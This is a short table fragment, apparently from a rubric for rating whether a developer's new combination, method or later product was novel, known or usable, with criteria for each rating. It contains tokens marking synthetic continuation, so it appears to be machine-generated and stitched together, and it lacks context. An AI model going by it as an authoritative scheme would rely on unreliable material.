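| New combination | 2, then 4 | Each part dealt with a visible failure and a trial was cheap for the risk | The parts did the same job, or published results advised against them |
| New method | 2: known | The developer had found it privately, or only routine work remained | It still needed real research |
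| Later product | 3: usable | The developer already had an equivalent | Nothing equivalent was open to it |
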